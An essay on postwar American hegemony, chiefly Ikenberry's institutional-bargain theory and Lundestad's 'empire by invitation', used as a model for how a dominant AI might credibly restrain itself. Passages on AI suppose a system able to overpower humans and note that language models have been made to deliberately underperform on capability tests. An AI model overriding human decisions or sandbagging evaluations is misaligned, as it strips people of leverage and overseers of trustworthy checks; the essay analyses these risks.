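# Hegemonic self-restraint through binding institutions as a model for a dominant AI

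## Why the strongest party has trouble making itself trusted

A hegemon is a state with far more military and economic strength than the others in its international order. It practises hegemonic self-restraint when it accepts limits on its own power so that weaker states will cooperate with it. These limits often take the form of binding institutions, which are organisations or treaties that make certain uses of power disadvantageous or procedurally difficult for their members, including the hegemon. The standard example is the United States, which between 1944 and 1951 led the founding of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the United Nations and NATO, and signed a security treaty with Japan.

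A dominant AI would face a similar difficulty. The term here means an AI system, or a population of systems, far more capable than humans and able to act on its own goals. People who could do little to stop such a system would want to know why they should believe its promises.

### The American position in 1945

By 1945 the United States made more than half of the world's manufactured goods, supplied over a third of world exports and held roughly two-thirds of the available gold reserves, according to the National WWII Museum's *Great Responsibilities and New Global Power*. Its share of all output was lower than the half that writers often credit it with. The economist Carmen Reinhart (2017) puts that share at nearly 30 per cent at the end of the war, and The Globalist's *Global Balance Sheet* gives 27.3 per cent for 1950, up from 19 per cent in 1913. George Kennan, who directed the State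 Department's Policy Planning Staff, wrote in the staff's *Review of Current Trends* of February 1948 that the United States had about half of the world's wealth and 6.3 per cent of its population. He concluded that other peoples, those of Asia above all, were bound to feel "envy and resentment".

The military lead was just as lopsided, though it shrank quickly as troops went home. More than 12 million Americans were on active duty when Japan surrendered, according to Oxford University Press's OUPblog. Middaugh, writing for the US Navy's history office, puts about 3.5 million American service members in the European theatre when the war there ended. The National WWII Museum's *Should the United States Keep Troops in Germany?*, which counts only the Army, reports almost 1.9 million soldiers in Europe at the end of the war and 79,000 by 1949.

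Until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, only the United States had atomic weapons. A stockpile table from the US Department of Energy lists 2 in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. The American lead was enormous by historical standards, but with so few bombs and the Soviet army in the middle of Europe, the United States was still far from able to overpower everyone at once.

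Weaker states feared both domination and abandonment by a country in this position, as the political scientist G. John Ikenberry (2000) puts it in *After Victory*. A dominating hegemon uses its strength to win every dispute over who gets what. An abandoning hegemon withdraws from the quarrels the war left behind and leaves its former partners to face their enemies and debts alone.

Contemporaries openly voiced the fear of domination, and the starkest statement came from a rival. In *Telegram from Nikolai Novikov, Soviet Ambassador to the US*, Novikov (1946) warned Moscow that the Truman administration meant to dominate the world politically, militarily and economically. A Soviet ambassador had his own reasons to write that, so his telegram is poor evidence of what the French or the Dutch thought. Europeans also had plain reasons to fear abandonment. They could watch the troopships leave,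 and they remembered that the United States had stayed out of the League of Nations after its own president had proposed it.

The two fears are hard to address together because what eases one tends to worsen the other. Stationing troops in an ally's country reassures the ally that it won't be abandoned, but can also make it more afraid of being dominated.

### Why a promise is not enough

A strong state can promise that it will neither dominate weaker states nor abandon them, but little would stop it from breaking that promise later. Suppose it offers a weak neighbour fair terms of trade for twenty years if the neighbour closes its arms factories. The neighbour closes them in the first year. In the fifth year, a new government in the strong state sees that it could gain by rewriting the terms. No court can compel it to keep them, the neighbour can no longer fight, and the factories would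 take years to rebuild.

The neighbour can work all of this out before it signs anything, so it refuses, keeps a factory running in secret, or looks for another protector. The strong state then loses an agreement it wanted, even if its leaders were sincere.

The strongest party faces a commitment problem. Others find a promise credible when they believe that the promiser will have an interest in keeping it or will be unable to break it. Strength undermines both reasons for belief, because a party that can break its word without penalty can offer only assurances of its good intentions, and a liar would offer the same assurances. Weaker parties often find it easier to be trusted. For example, a king who appoints the judges may have to pay more for a loan than a shopkeeper whom the bank can sue. The problem grows if the strong party is still gaining strength, because a promise it makes today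 must hold later, when it will be more tempted to break it. Formal models of bargaining make this point precise.

American planners recognised this problem in other strong states. In the Policy Planning Staff review, Kennan wrote that the West could not rely on the Germans to restrain themselves, and that Germany's neighbours needed "mechanical and automatic safeguards" against any misuse of its larger population and industry. He suggested putting the industries of the Ruhr under international ownership or control, and interweaving the German economy with the rest of Europe as much as possible. He also thought any understanding with the Kremlin would last only as long as the circumstances that had produced it. The victors could impose safeguards on Germany because they occupied it, but nobody could impose them on the United States, which would have to accept any restraint by choice.

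### What a victor can do, and what the others can do about it

Scholars trace the difficulty to anarchy, by which they mean only that no government stands above states. Anarchy in this sense is compatible with long periods of calm. A tenant cheated by a landlord can go to a court that has bailiffs to enforce its rulings, whereas a small state cheated by a large one may find a court but no one to enforce its decision.

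Hegemony exists when one state's lead is so large that it can organise relations among the rest. Other states may respond by balancing, which means building up their own forces or joining with others against the threat. An alliance is an agreement to give military help, and for most of history states treated alliances as temporary. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 went further, with a standing pledge to treat an attack on one member as an attack on all. Ikenberry uses "institution", the broadest of these terms, for the formal and informal organisations, rules, routines and practices within which states act.

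In *After Victory*, G. John Ikenberry compares the winner of a major war to someone who receives a windfall. The winner gains its new strength just as the war has destroyed the old rules, which is why moments such as 1648, 1713, 1815, 1919 and 1945 mattered so much. It can dominate the other states, abandon them, or institutionalise its position by drawing them into a lasting order that they have reason to support. The third choice requires strategic restraint, which means giving up some present use of power to gain a more durable and accepted position.

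Ikenberry says restraint limits the "returns to power", or what a party can extract from others because it is stronger at a given moment. His model is elections in a constitutional democracy, where the losing party hands over the government without a fight because it expects to lose only some things, and only for a time. He builds on this comparison in his larger thesis about why victors and weaker states would both accept such a bargain.

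This course was not inevitable in the 1940s. The Policy Planning Staff review contains something close to each of the three options, each for a different part of the world. In China, Kennan wanted to end American commitments as fast as possible. He wanted to keep effective control over Japan and the Philippines as the cornerstones of Pacific security, and he expected that the United States would soon have to deal in "straight power concepts". In western Europe, he advised the government to temper its policies on Germany to win the support of Germany's neighbours, who would have to live with the result. Yet he distrusted universal organisations such as the United Nations and worried that their procedures would entangle American policy at decisive moments. This evidence suggests that the case for restraint was strongest where Washington most needed willing partners.

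Two older theories deal with the same problem without relying on the strongest state to restrain itself. In balance-of-power theory, whose best-known modern form is Kenneth Waltz's, nobody has to trust the strongest state, because the others arm or combine against it until its strength no longer threatens them. States guard their independence and avoid entangling institutions. Hegemonic stability theory starts from the benefits of having a leader. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in 1973 that the world economy collapsed in the 1930s partly because no country led it, and Robert Gilpin extended the idea to world politics. On this view, the hegemon supplies things that everyone uses, such as a stable currency, and uses rewards and threats to get other states to cooperate. Gilpin allowed some role for prestige and shared values, but he expected the order to last only as long as the hegemon's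 lead and then to end in another great war.

The end of the Cold War challenged these theories. With the Soviet Union gone, balance-of-power theorists expected NATO to weaken and American allies to drift into rivalry. At the end of the 1990s, Ikenberry found very little sign of either, and he took this as evidence that institutions had made American power tolerable. He also reports William Wohlforth's less flattering explanation from 1999, that the United States was so far ahead it would have been pointless to balance against it.

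Weaker states acquiesce when they choose to cooperate with a hegemon rather than resist it, balance against it or leave. They may do so because they trust it or because they see no alternative, and it is hard to tell which from their behaviour. Acquiescence alone is therefore weak evidence that a hegemon has reassured anyone, which matters a good deal once the stronger party is an AI.

### The question for a dominant AI

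An AI that could overpower humans might still want their cooperation, because it runs on chips, electricity and labour that people supply. ("Want" here describes the goals an AI reliably acts on and implies nothing about its inner life.) It might instead want only to give them a reason not to resist, because even failed resistance would be a nuisance. The difference affects how long any reassurance would last. An AI that needs human work has a continuing reason to treat the workers tolerably, whereas one that wants only to avoid resistance loses that reason once resistance is impossible.

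In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) builds a bargaining model around these two sources of leverage, meaning what a weaker party can withhold from a stronger one or inflict on it. In the model, an AI that does not care about humans will leave them as well off as they were before AI only while the two sources together are large enough to cover the share of resources that humans need. Mohseni assumes that both sources shrink as AI becomes more capable, which is open to dispute.

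The same work warns that an agreement can be peaceful and acceptable to both sides and still leave the weaker side worse off than if the two had never met, because the weaker side compares the offer with a fight it would lose. Avoiding a war with an AI would therefore be a low bar for success. The harder question is whether an AI able to override human decisions could bind its own later conduct in a way that people could check, and on terms that gave them good reason to cooperate or to refrain from resisting.

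If a powerful AI remains a tool of a state or company, Mohseni points out, everyone else is dealing with the people who control it. The older question of how much those people care about outsiders then replaces the question of alignment, meaning how much weight an AI's own goals give to human interests. The history of hegemony applies fairly directly to a state that controls such an AI, since it still has a government, officials and allies, and may have voters. But Jan Kulveit and coauthors, whom Mohseni cites, argue that states have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought, and that automation would remove that reliance.

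People could not take any of this political machinery for granted with a dominant AI. Some cases would also be hard to classify. A company might believe that it controls a system that actually pursues goals nobody at the company chose. A promise from the company would then give little assurance, even if it were sincere.

The American case may have depended on conditions that no treaty created, such as America's need for its weaker partners. Kennan thought western Europe had to unite in some form to hold out against Moscow, and Washington cared whether it did. It is unclear whether a far more capable AI would need anything from humans as badly, or for how long.

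A dominant party is also easier to trust when others can see how it makes decisions. Foreign governments could follow debates in Congress and hear Americans attack their own government's policy. It is unclear what would give people a similar view into an AI's decisions, especially since researchers have already gotten language models to deliberately underperform on tests of their abilities.

No authority above the United States could enforce its commitments, so whatever held it to them came from its own politics or from what its partners could withhold. Mohseni argues that if laws were to bind an AI after humans had lost all leverage, the enforcer would have to be another AI or a constraint inside the AI itself, and people would have to ask the same questions about that enforcer.

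The last condition is that the party making a commitment remains recognisably the same party over time. The historical literature seldom needs to state this because states ordinarily meet it. The United States that joined NATO in 1949 had the same constitution and was bound by the same treaty ten years later. But developers copy, modify and retire AI systems, so it is unclear which successors one version's commitment would bind.

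## The bargain that trades restraint for acquiescence

A state that has just won a great war can usually get more from other states now than it will be able to in thirty years, because they are weak and may well recover. In Ikenberry's theory, this makes a trade possible. The leader takes less than it could while it is strong, and in return the weaker states accept rules that will keep favouring it after its lead has shrunk.

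### How the bargain works

A winning state that used its new power to settle disputes over borders or debts in its favour would have to win each one separately, against states with good reason to arm, ally with each other or wait for a better moment. Ikenberry argues that a far-sighted winner therefore practises strategic restraint, agreeing to consult others before it acts and to follow rules it could have ignored.

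In return, the weaker states join the order while they are weak and commit to staying when they are stronger. In *Getting Hegemony Right*, Ikenberry calls this an "institutional bargain" in which Washington lost some of its freedom to act alone, and its partners gave up some of their own freedom in exchange for a more restrained and reliable America.

Dean Rusk, then secretary of state, described much the same exchange to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 1965. He said that each of the United States' more than 4,300 treaties and international agreements limited its freedom of action, and that in return it could better predict what other countries would do. But Rusk was defending government policy, and the United States sent combat troops to Vietnam that same year, so the number of treaties is weak evidence of how much they constrained it.

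The institutions have to make both sides' promises believable. Their main method is security binding, a term Ikenberry (2001) uses in *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy*. States that might become enemies join the same alliance instead of forming alliances against each other. Their officials then meet regularly, which makes it harder for any state to surprise the others and easier for each to influence the others' plans. A leader that binds itself this way gives up some discretion and gains cooperation without coercion.

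As such arrangements accumulate, the order takes on what Ikenberry calls constitutional characteristics. Agreed rules, and not just rival armies or the leader's strength, then limit what any state can do with an advantage. Real orders can be more or less constitutional. Suppose a large state and a small one quarrel over a tariff worth 10 million dollars. If the large state can threaten to close its market, it may get nine million. If both accept a panel's ruling, it may get six million, or lose. The small state can accept losing such a case for the same reason that a party can accept losing an election.

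Reviewing the book, the historian Alex Roland singles out the proposition that stable orders combine "low returns to power and high returns to institutions", which he regards as another way of saying that might should not make right (Roland 2003). Ikenberry expects the order to last because of the high returns to institutions. An institution yields increasing returns when it becomes more valuable as more states use it and adapt to it. The result is path dependence, in which early choices determine how difficult later ones will be. A country that has wired its houses for one kind of plug could switch to a better kind, but it would have to replace every socket.

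Governments plan their armies around an alliance, and firms build factories because a trade agreement has opened a market. A state that leaves after thirty years loses much of this investment. States that want a different order must also build one, and Ikenberry thinks this burden probably helped deter the other major states from trying in the 1990s. He adds in *A World of Our Making* that open trade creates a growing number of firms and interest groups with a stake in preserving the system.

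### Why he calls institutions sticky

Ikenberry contrasts this account with two others. In the neoliberal view, which owes most to the political scientist Robert Keohane, states create institutions much as firms sign contracts. An institution lowers transaction costs, the costs of negotiating an agreement and checking that everyone keeps it. He calls this theory "unsticky" because it explains an institution by the problem it solves. In the constructivist view, institutions are shared understandings that shape how states see themselves, and therefore what they want. Ikenberry calls this theory "disembodied".

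In Ikenberry's "sticky" theory, states build institutions that then constrain them. The constraint comes from offices, rules and routines, which give some people more influence than others and make some policies easier to carry out. The order in which states adopt the rules matters because later rules have to fit around earlier ones.

Keohane argued that institutions matter most after hegemony, when a declining leader can no longer keep order alone. Ikenberry thinks they also matter at the start of hegemony, when the leader is strongest and other states have the most to fear.

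*Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* (Ikenberry, 1998) also credits binding institutions with NATO's survival after the Cold War, but that survival fits all three theories. A neoliberal could reply that NATO still saved its members the trouble of negotiating new arrangements, and a constructivist could say that the members had come to think of themselves as one community.

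Ikenberry also uses the sticky theory to explain why Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO. He argues that they saw that Western institutions made Germany and its allies less likely to exploit Soviet weakness. That may have made the decision easier, but the Soviet Union was by then in deep economic trouble and had few good ways to prevent unification.

*After Victory* goes further and claims that ties among the industrial democracies had become so deep that cheating could not happen or would hardly matter. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, doubts that such institutions effectively limit a hegemon's power. The bargain needs much less than Ikenberry claims here, because a state will stay if it would lose more than it would gain by leaving.

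### When restraint pays

An invented example shows when a leader would want this bargain. Suppose a leader that dominates the others collects 10 units a year for five years. By then the others have recovered and begun to resist, and the leader gets only 2 units a year after that. A leader that binds itself gets 6 units every year, which is 4 fewer than the dominating leader in each of the first five years and 4 more in each year after. If it values every year equally, it breaks even after ten years.

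Governments usually care more about the near future. Let δ be the value today of one unit received a year from now, so that a unit received in five years is worth δ⁵. Counting the first year's gains in full, the leader compares:

- Dominating: 10(1 − δ⁵)/(1 − δ) + 2δ⁵/(1 − δ)
- Binding: 6/(1 − δ)

Binding is worth more when the leader values a unit five years away at more than half a unit today (δ⁵ > 0.5, or δ above about 0.87). The table shows how the answer changes with the leader's patience, the length of its lead and the durability of the rules.

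| The leader's situation | δ | Value of dominating | Value of binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient; resistance begins after 5 years | 0.95 | 76 | 120 |
| Impatient; resistance begins after 5 years | 0.80 | 37 | 30 |
| Patient; resistance begins after 15 years | 0.95 | 126 | 120 |
| Patient; resistance begins after 5 years, and the rules collapse at the same time | 0.95 | 76 | 58 |

Binding is more attractive to a leader that expects to decline soon. A patient leader that expects to stay dominant for only five years should bind itself, but one that expects fifteen years does slightly better by dominating. In *A World of Our Making*, Ikenberry urges Americans to reason like the leader that expects to decline sooner. He asks what kind of order they would like to see in 2020 or 2030, when their country will be less powerful.

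The last row of the table shows why he emphasizes lock-in so heavily. If the others drop the rules as soon as they recover, the leader has given up 4 units a year for five years and gets nothing in return. With δ at 0.95, binding is the better choice only if the leader still receives more than about 3.2 units a year under the rules after its decline.

These numbers come from treating the leading state as a single rational decision-maker. In practice, a president who faces an election in two years may care very little about his country's position in twenty, even if his diplomats care a great deal.

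### The power gap and the type of state

Ikenberry uses two variables to predict how far a victor will go towards an institutional order. The first is the size of the gap in power after the war. He expects a wider gap to produce more binding. It gives the leader more capacity to bind, since the leader has more to offer and can more easily give up short-term gains for long-term ones. It also makes weaker states more willing to agree, because they have more reason to fear domination or abandonment.

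His other variable is whether the states involved are democracies. He expects democracies to bind themselves more successfully than autocracies, partly because outsiders can see how they make decisions. He therefore expects the most institutional order after a war that leaves one democracy far more powerful than several others, and the least institutional order after a war that leaves a group of autocracies roughly equal in power.

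Roland points out that Ikenberry assumes the victorious state wants more than power and territory for their own sake. A victor that values conquest in itself would give up far more by restraining itself than the example allows.

A very large power gap may delay resistance for a long time, and the table in the worked example shows that this can tip even a patient leader towards domination. Ikenberry later conceded a similar point. In "Crisis of the Old Order", the opening chapter of *Liberal Leviathan* (2011), he writes that unipolarity, a world with a single great power, had to some extent reduced America's incentive to bind itself to global rules, and that the incentive rises again if the United States sees its position weakening.

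The two books together suggest that restraint is most likely from a leader that is far enough ahead to have something to give away, but not so far ahead that it can stop worrying about other states. *Summer Reading*, a Council on Foreign Relations review of *Liberal Leviathan*, says conditions for a bargain are best when a highly dominant leader can credibly promise restraint and other states are willing to be locked in. It adds that the United States was already in relative decline. Timing therefore matters too, because a declining leader may want the bargain more than before but have less to offer for it.

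### 1815, 1919 and 1945

Ikenberry leaves the settlements of 1648 and 1713 out of his detailed comparison because he finds in them no binding institutions of the kind he wants to explain. The leading states of those years separated and balanced power. He compares three later settlements in which the leading state tried to use institutions, with different results.

After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain offered to restrain its power if the other great powers would commit themselves to a common order. They agreed to consult regularly, an arrangement known as the Concert of Europe. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Ikenberry quotes, says statesmen of the time came to believe that they could best contain a menacing state by keeping close ties with it.

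The powers would not go as far as a general security guarantee. Ikenberry blames this mainly on their political systems, which made it hard to give binding promises. Russian foreign policy, for instance, depended on the highly personal and eccentric views of Tsar Alexander I. Britain's lead in power was also much smaller than the American lead in 1945, which might explain the modest result just as well.

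In 1919 the United States offered the League of Nations. President Woodrow Wilson expected democracy to spread through Europe, after which a community of democracies could govern itself without the United States ruling it. British and French leaders felt he was lecturing them on how to reform their politics while withholding a practical commitment to defend them. They joined the League but never got the commitment they most wanted, and the Senate refused to approve American membership.

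Ikenberry believes a bargain was within reach. He attributes the failure to Wilson's stubborn convictions about law and institutions, poor use of American power and conflicting interests among the allies. These explanations may be right, but they lie outside his two variables. The United States was ahead and the main Western powers were democracies, so his model would predict more than happened. The Senate's role is especially awkward for him, because a legislature that can hold a president to his promises can also stop him from making them.

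The offer in 1945 was much larger. The United States gave its partners military protection and access to American markets, technology and supplies in return for diplomatic, economic and logistical support. The State Department first proposed a system of free trade that would largely run itself, but the British and other Europeans feared another depression and wanted more control over their economies. Washington used its money to press them. A 1946 loan agreement required Britain to make the pound convertible (freely exchangeable for other currencies), but that arrangement failed. In Ikenberry's account, the United States eventually moved a long way from its original proposals.

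Germany was the hardest part of the settlement. The United States wanted West German soldiers for the Cold War, which alarmed the countries that Germany had recently occupied. John McCloy, a senior American official in Germany, insisted that any German force be an integral part of a larger international organisation. France and the other partners could accept German rearmament because NATO both constrained Germany and kept the United States committed to Europe.

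Ikenberry admits that the American bargain was "largely implicit". Different parts of the government pursued different projects, and the order grew out of a series of separate agreements. The trade of restraint for acquiescence is therefore his reconstruction of their combined effect, and some of the participants may not have seen it that way. In 1948, for example, Kennan hoped to find a pattern of relationships that would let the United States "maintain this position of disparity". A leader could restrain itself to preserve its advantage, but Kennan's phrase includes no promise to other states.

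The bargain was strongest in the West. In *A World of Our Making*, Ikenberry says that it gave way to more traditional imperial and great-power domination as American influence spread to Asia, Latin America and the developing world. The same country, with the same constitution, showed much less restraint in some places than in others, so democracy alone cannot explain the difference.

Three settlements are too few to separate the possible causes. In 1945 the power gap was at its widest, the main partners were democracies or about to become democracies, and the Soviet Union gave them all a reason to stay together. Ikenberry acknowledges that the Cold War makes it hard to judge how much the institutions contributed, so he relies heavily on what happened after it ended. In *Pushing Restraint* (2001), the historian J. M. Roberts wanted more history in Ikenberry's book.

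### Why would the weak agree?

Ikenberry himself raises the weaker side's most obvious objection, which is that a weak state makes itself easier to dominate by tying itself to a hegemon. If it expects the hegemon to decline, it might do better to stay out and wait for a better deal.

To extend the earlier example to such a state, suppose it gets 4 units a year if it accepts the bargain. If it refuses, it gets nothing for five years while the leader dominates it, then 6 units a year once the leader has weakened. With δ at 0.95, waiting is worth 93 units and accepting 80, so a patient state waits. With δ at 0.85, waiting is worth only 18 units and accepting 27, so the state accepts. Waiting is the better choice when δ is above about 0.92.

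A war that leaves the winner rich and everyone else short of food and fuel lets the leader plan ahead while weaker states must meet immediate needs. How long the leader expects to dominate also matters. If the weak state would have to wait fifteen years instead of five, even a patient weak state should accept the bargain, because waiting is worth only 56 units. This supports Ikenberry's claim that a wide power gap makes weaker states keener on a bargain, though the same fifteen years made the leader less keen.

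Once the leader has declined, a state inside the bargain could gain 2 units a year by breaking away. With δ at 0.85, that gain is worth about 13 units, so the state will stay only if it would lose more than that by leaving. The prospect of such a loss reassures the leader that its partners will stay loyal, but it could also trap them if the leader turned out to be worse than it had promised. A weak state therefore has reason to examine, before it joins, how much it would lose by leaving.

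Ikenberry replies that the institutions also bind the leader, and that many governments feared American departure more than American control. Several European governments asked the United States to get involved. Still, the partners were not all equally free to change their minds. In the 1950s, amid speculation that a Social Democratic leader might win a German election and ask the Americans to leave, an Eisenhower administration official joked that the United States would respond by doubling its forces there.

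## Why Western Europe consented to American leadership after 1945

In his well-known article "Empire by Invitation?" (*Journal of Peace Research*, 1986), the Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad argued that the United States acquired something like an empire in Western Europe between 1945 and 1952, and that West Europeans encouraged it to do so through repeated requests for American involvement.

### What Lundestad means by empire and invitation

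Lundestad uses "empire" loosely, to mean a hierarchy of states in which one is clearly much stronger than the rest and has considerable influence over them. This comes close to what others call hegemony. In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 5*, Wohlforth, Layne and colleagues (2014) debated a later book of his that kept the term. One reviewer, the political scientist Robert Lieber, objected that influence is not the same as direct control. That is a fair objection to the word, but it does not refute Lundestad's claim about invitations.

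The invitations Lundestad describes came mainly from governments, which asked for credits, arms, a treaty and American troops. He treats public opinion as supporting evidence. He also concedes that the United States had strategic and economic reasons to be in Europe and would not have come just because it was invited. In *Empire by Integration*, he adds that Washington protected its superior position but left Europeans unusually free to organise themselves.

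If he is right, European requests should generally come before American commitments, and Europeans should sometimes get their way on the terms.

### The loan of 1945

Britain was the first to ask for American help. In August 1945 the United States abruptly ended Lend-Lease, its wartime supply programme for allies. According to *What's the Context?* (2020), a British government history of the negotiations, the economist John Maynard Keynes went to Washington hoping for a grant, or at least an interest-free loan, in recognition of Britain's wartime sacrifices. The Americans would lend only at interest, and they also asked for concessions such as longer leases on military bases.

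The UK Government's *Financial Agreement* (1946) gave Britain a credit of $3.75 billion at 2 per cent, repayable in 50 annual instalments from the end of 1951. Payments on the full amount were about $119 million a year. Britain could skip a year's interest if the International Monetary Fund certified that the country's foreign earnings had fallen below a set level.

In return, Britain had to make the pound convertible for current trade within a year of the agreement taking effect on 15 July 1946. Any limits it placed on the quantity of imports could not discriminate against American goods. The Americans made some concessions on timing. US State Department records show that they had wanted convertibility by June 1946, then accepted the end of that year, and finally offered the one-year deadline when the British asked for no fixed date.

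Some British ministers and officials wanted to refuse the American offer, and others thought Washington would improve it if they waited. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, persuaded the Cabinet to accept. He wanted to revive trade with Europe and, above all, to stay close to the United States.

Convertibility lasted five weeks. Anyone who earned pounds by trading with Britain could exchange them for dollars, and most of the world wanted dollars because the United States had the goods. Each exchange drained the reserves the loan was supposed to support. Washington had foreseen some of the trouble. Letters in Hansard's *Sterling Convertibility Correspondence* show that the United States let Britain postpone the obligation for 14 countries, including France and the Soviet Union, until September 1947.

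This was not enough, and in mid-August the British Cabinet decided to suspend convertibility and notify the Americans without consulting them. A British official, Sir Wilfrid Eady, told the US Treasury that the step appeared to violate the agreement, according to a document in the archive of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.

The American reaction was mild. The *Press* reported in *Denial Given in Washington* (1947) that Treasury Secretary John Snyder called the suspension "a breathing spell". Britain temporarily lost access to the last $400 million of the loan, but Snyder and leading members of Congress agreed in December to release it, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. The United States had used its wealth to impose a condition that Britain could not meet, then chose not to punish Britain severely for breaking it, although it was free to do so.

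### The Marshall Plan

By then the United States had made a larger offer. On 5 June 1947 Secretary of State George Marshall proposed American aid for European recovery and said that the Europeans should draw up the programme together. Washington moved first in this case, though it already knew of European shortages and had received appeals for help. Bevin and his French counterpart, Georges Bidault, quickly called a conference in Paris. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, attended the first talks but walked out.

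Sixteen governments went on with the Marshall Plan talks without the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. After the Americans warned them that an earlier estimate of their needs was too high, they lowered it to about $22 billion over four years. The United States provided about $13 billion between 1948 and 1952, mostly in grants, and Britain received the largest share.

The United States gave up some control over how its aid was divided. In April 1948 the recipients created the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC), where each government presented its import plans and the others could question them. The members then recommended how to divide the year's aid. France, for example, had to defend its requests before countries that would get less if France got more. Complaints about the shares therefore went to other Europeans as well as to Washington.

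The United States kept final control over Marshall Plan aid. Congress approved the money a year at a time, the American aid agency made the final allocations, and each recipient signed a separate agreement with the United States. Washington also had some control over counterpart funds. For example, a French farmer who received an American tractor paid for it in francs, which went into a special account that the French government needed American approval to spend.

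The United States did not get everything it wanted in return for its aid. American officials pressed for a European customs union and a strong OEEC, but Britain resisted both and continued to receive aid.

### Bevin's search for an alliance

Talks among the wartime allies over Germany collapsed in December 1947. Bevin then proposed to Marshall a group of West European states backed by the United States, and in January 1948 he presented the idea to the House of Commons as a "Western Union". American officials wanted the Europeans to show first what they would do for one another.

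On 17 March 1948, three weeks after the communist takeover in Czechoslovakia, Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the Brussels Treaty, a fifty-year pact. Each promised to give any member attacked in Europe all the military and other help in its power. The five countries could hardly have held off the Soviet army, and Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, hoped the treaty would draw in the United States.

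President Truman needed the support of the Senate, which had kept the country out of the League of Nations. In June 1948 the Senate adopted the Vandenberg Resolution by 64 votes to 4. This non-binding resolution advised the president to pursue American association with regional defence arrangements, provided that the United States joined by its own constitutional process and the other members made serious efforts to defend themselves.

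Negotiations began that summer, and twelve states signed the North Atlantic Treaty on 4 April 1949. Its wording had to satisfy both the Europeans, who had asked for a firm guarantee, and the senators, who wanted to preserve Congress's right to decide on war.

### What the North Atlantic Treaty promises

Article 5 of the *North Atlantic Treaty* commits NATO members to treat an armed attack on any of them in Europe or North America as an attack on all. Each member will then immediately assist the victim by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force".

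The word "it" refers to each ally separately. If the Soviet Union had attacked Norway, the United States could have sent an army, or it could have sent ammunition and said it judged nothing more necessary. Doing nothing would have been hard to reconcile with the promise to assist, but no court or vote of the allies could have ordered the United States to fight. This was a weaker promise than the one in the Brussels Treaty. Article 11 also requires each member to carry out the treaty by its own constitutional processes.

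*NATO's Response to Aggression*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, attributes the treaty's careful wording to the United States, which did not want to be drawn into a war by European aggression or to have to defend European colonies. The Europeans won at least one exception, as the text published by the United Nations (1949) extends the guarantee to "the Algerian departments of France". The French and American governments agreed to this without consulting most Algerians.

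Other articles gave the smaller allies some voice, meaning the ability to influence a stronger partner's decisions. Any member can call for consultation if it considers itself or another member threatened. Every member sits on the governing council, and all must agree before the alliance invites a new member, so Luxembourg has the same veto over invitations as the United States.

Article 13 of the North Atlantic Treaty allows any member to leave one year after giving notice, once the treaty has been in force for twenty years, a condition met in August 1969. The treaty sets no penalty for leaving and does not require the other members' approval. The departing member notifies the United States government, which then informs the rest.

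The right of exit protected a small ally from permanent membership in an alliance that had turned against its interests. It also limited the Europeans' legal hold on the United States, which could interpret its promise for itself and, after the first twenty years, end it on a year's notice.

The United States made mostly political concessions. It abandoned a long tradition of avoiding peacetime alliances in Europe and publicly pledged to defend its allies, so failing to defend them would have badly damaged its reputation.

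The treaty let Washington decide how much help to give, and it soon gave more than the text required. In 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson assured senators that the treaty would not oblige the United States to send substantial numbers of troops to Europe, but Congress provided about $1 billion in arms for the allies that autumn. After North Korea invaded the South in 1950, European governments wanted more protection, and in 1951 Truman sent four more divisions to Europe.

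### The payments union

The United States changed its terms most for the European Payments Union of 1950. In the late 1940s West European countries were short of dollars and did much of their trade bilaterally, with each country trying to avoid owing its partner. If France owed Belgium 100, Belgium owed the Netherlands 100 and the Netherlands owed France 100, each might cut its imports to save dollars, even though the three debts cancelled out.

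Every month, the European Payments Union offset each member's debts to the other members against its claims on them, leaving a single balance with the union. A country in deficit paid part of its balance in gold or dollars and received credit for the rest. Trade inside Europe could therefore grow without using up scarce dollars.

To make this work, members removed quotas on one another's goods and kept many of their restrictions on goods from the dollar area. A French importer might be free to buy a Belgian machine but need a licence for a cheaper American one. US Treasury officials disliked the arrangement, but the American aid agency supported it, and the United States contributed $350 million to the union's working capital.

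At Washington's insistence, the 1945 loan agreement barred Britain from discriminating against American goods until the end of 1951. Before that clause expired, the United States began paying for a system that depended on such discrimination.

American officials expected the discrimination to be temporary, and they could decide how much money to put in. They had to wait years for the open system they had wanted in 1945. American Foreign Relations' *International Monetary Fund and World Bank* notes that after Britain's attempt at convertibility failed in 1947, no country tried to make a major currency anything close to fully convertible until the end of 1958. Europeans had shown that the original terms were unworkable, and the United States accepted European terms instead.

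### Other explanations for consent

The obvious alternative to Lundestad's thesis is that Western Europe accepted American leadership because it feared the Soviet Union. Ikenberry (2005) says in *Power and liberal order* that it is unclear whether a formal alliance would have emerged without the Cold War, although he thinks Europe and the United States would probably have created some kind of security relationship. Fear of the Soviet Union explains why the allies gave their support in return for protection much better than it explains why the United States agreed to consult them and follow rules.

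Fear of the Soviet Union does not explain the whole sequence. Bevin argued for the American loan in 1945, when he still saw Britain as a bridge between East and West. France also worried about Germany, and the Brussels Treaty explicitly mentioned a return of German aggression. Besides, people can consent to something because they are afraid. Fear explains why the Europeans invited the Americans, and it would undermine the thesis only if the Americans had created the danger in order to be invited.

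Economic need is more troubling because the United States could make it worse by withholding money. In 1945 Britain had to choose between the American terms and severe austerity, and *What's the Context?* describes the result as effectively accepting "client status". The dependence was probably less extreme by 1948. The economic historian Alan Milward argued that Europe's recovery was already under way before Marshall aid arrived, and that the aid mainly allowed governments to keep investment high. On this view, governments could have survived the slower growth and harder politics that refusing would have caused.

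Western Europeans were divided over inviting American leadership. In France, the Communist Party came first in the November 1946 election with about 28 per cent of the vote, and in Italy an alliance of communists and socialists won 31 per cent in April 1948. Many of these voters opposed the American connection. Before the Italian election, the United States secretly funded the Christian Democrats, and Marshall warned that aid would end if the communists won, so the United States was helping to choose the government that would invite it.

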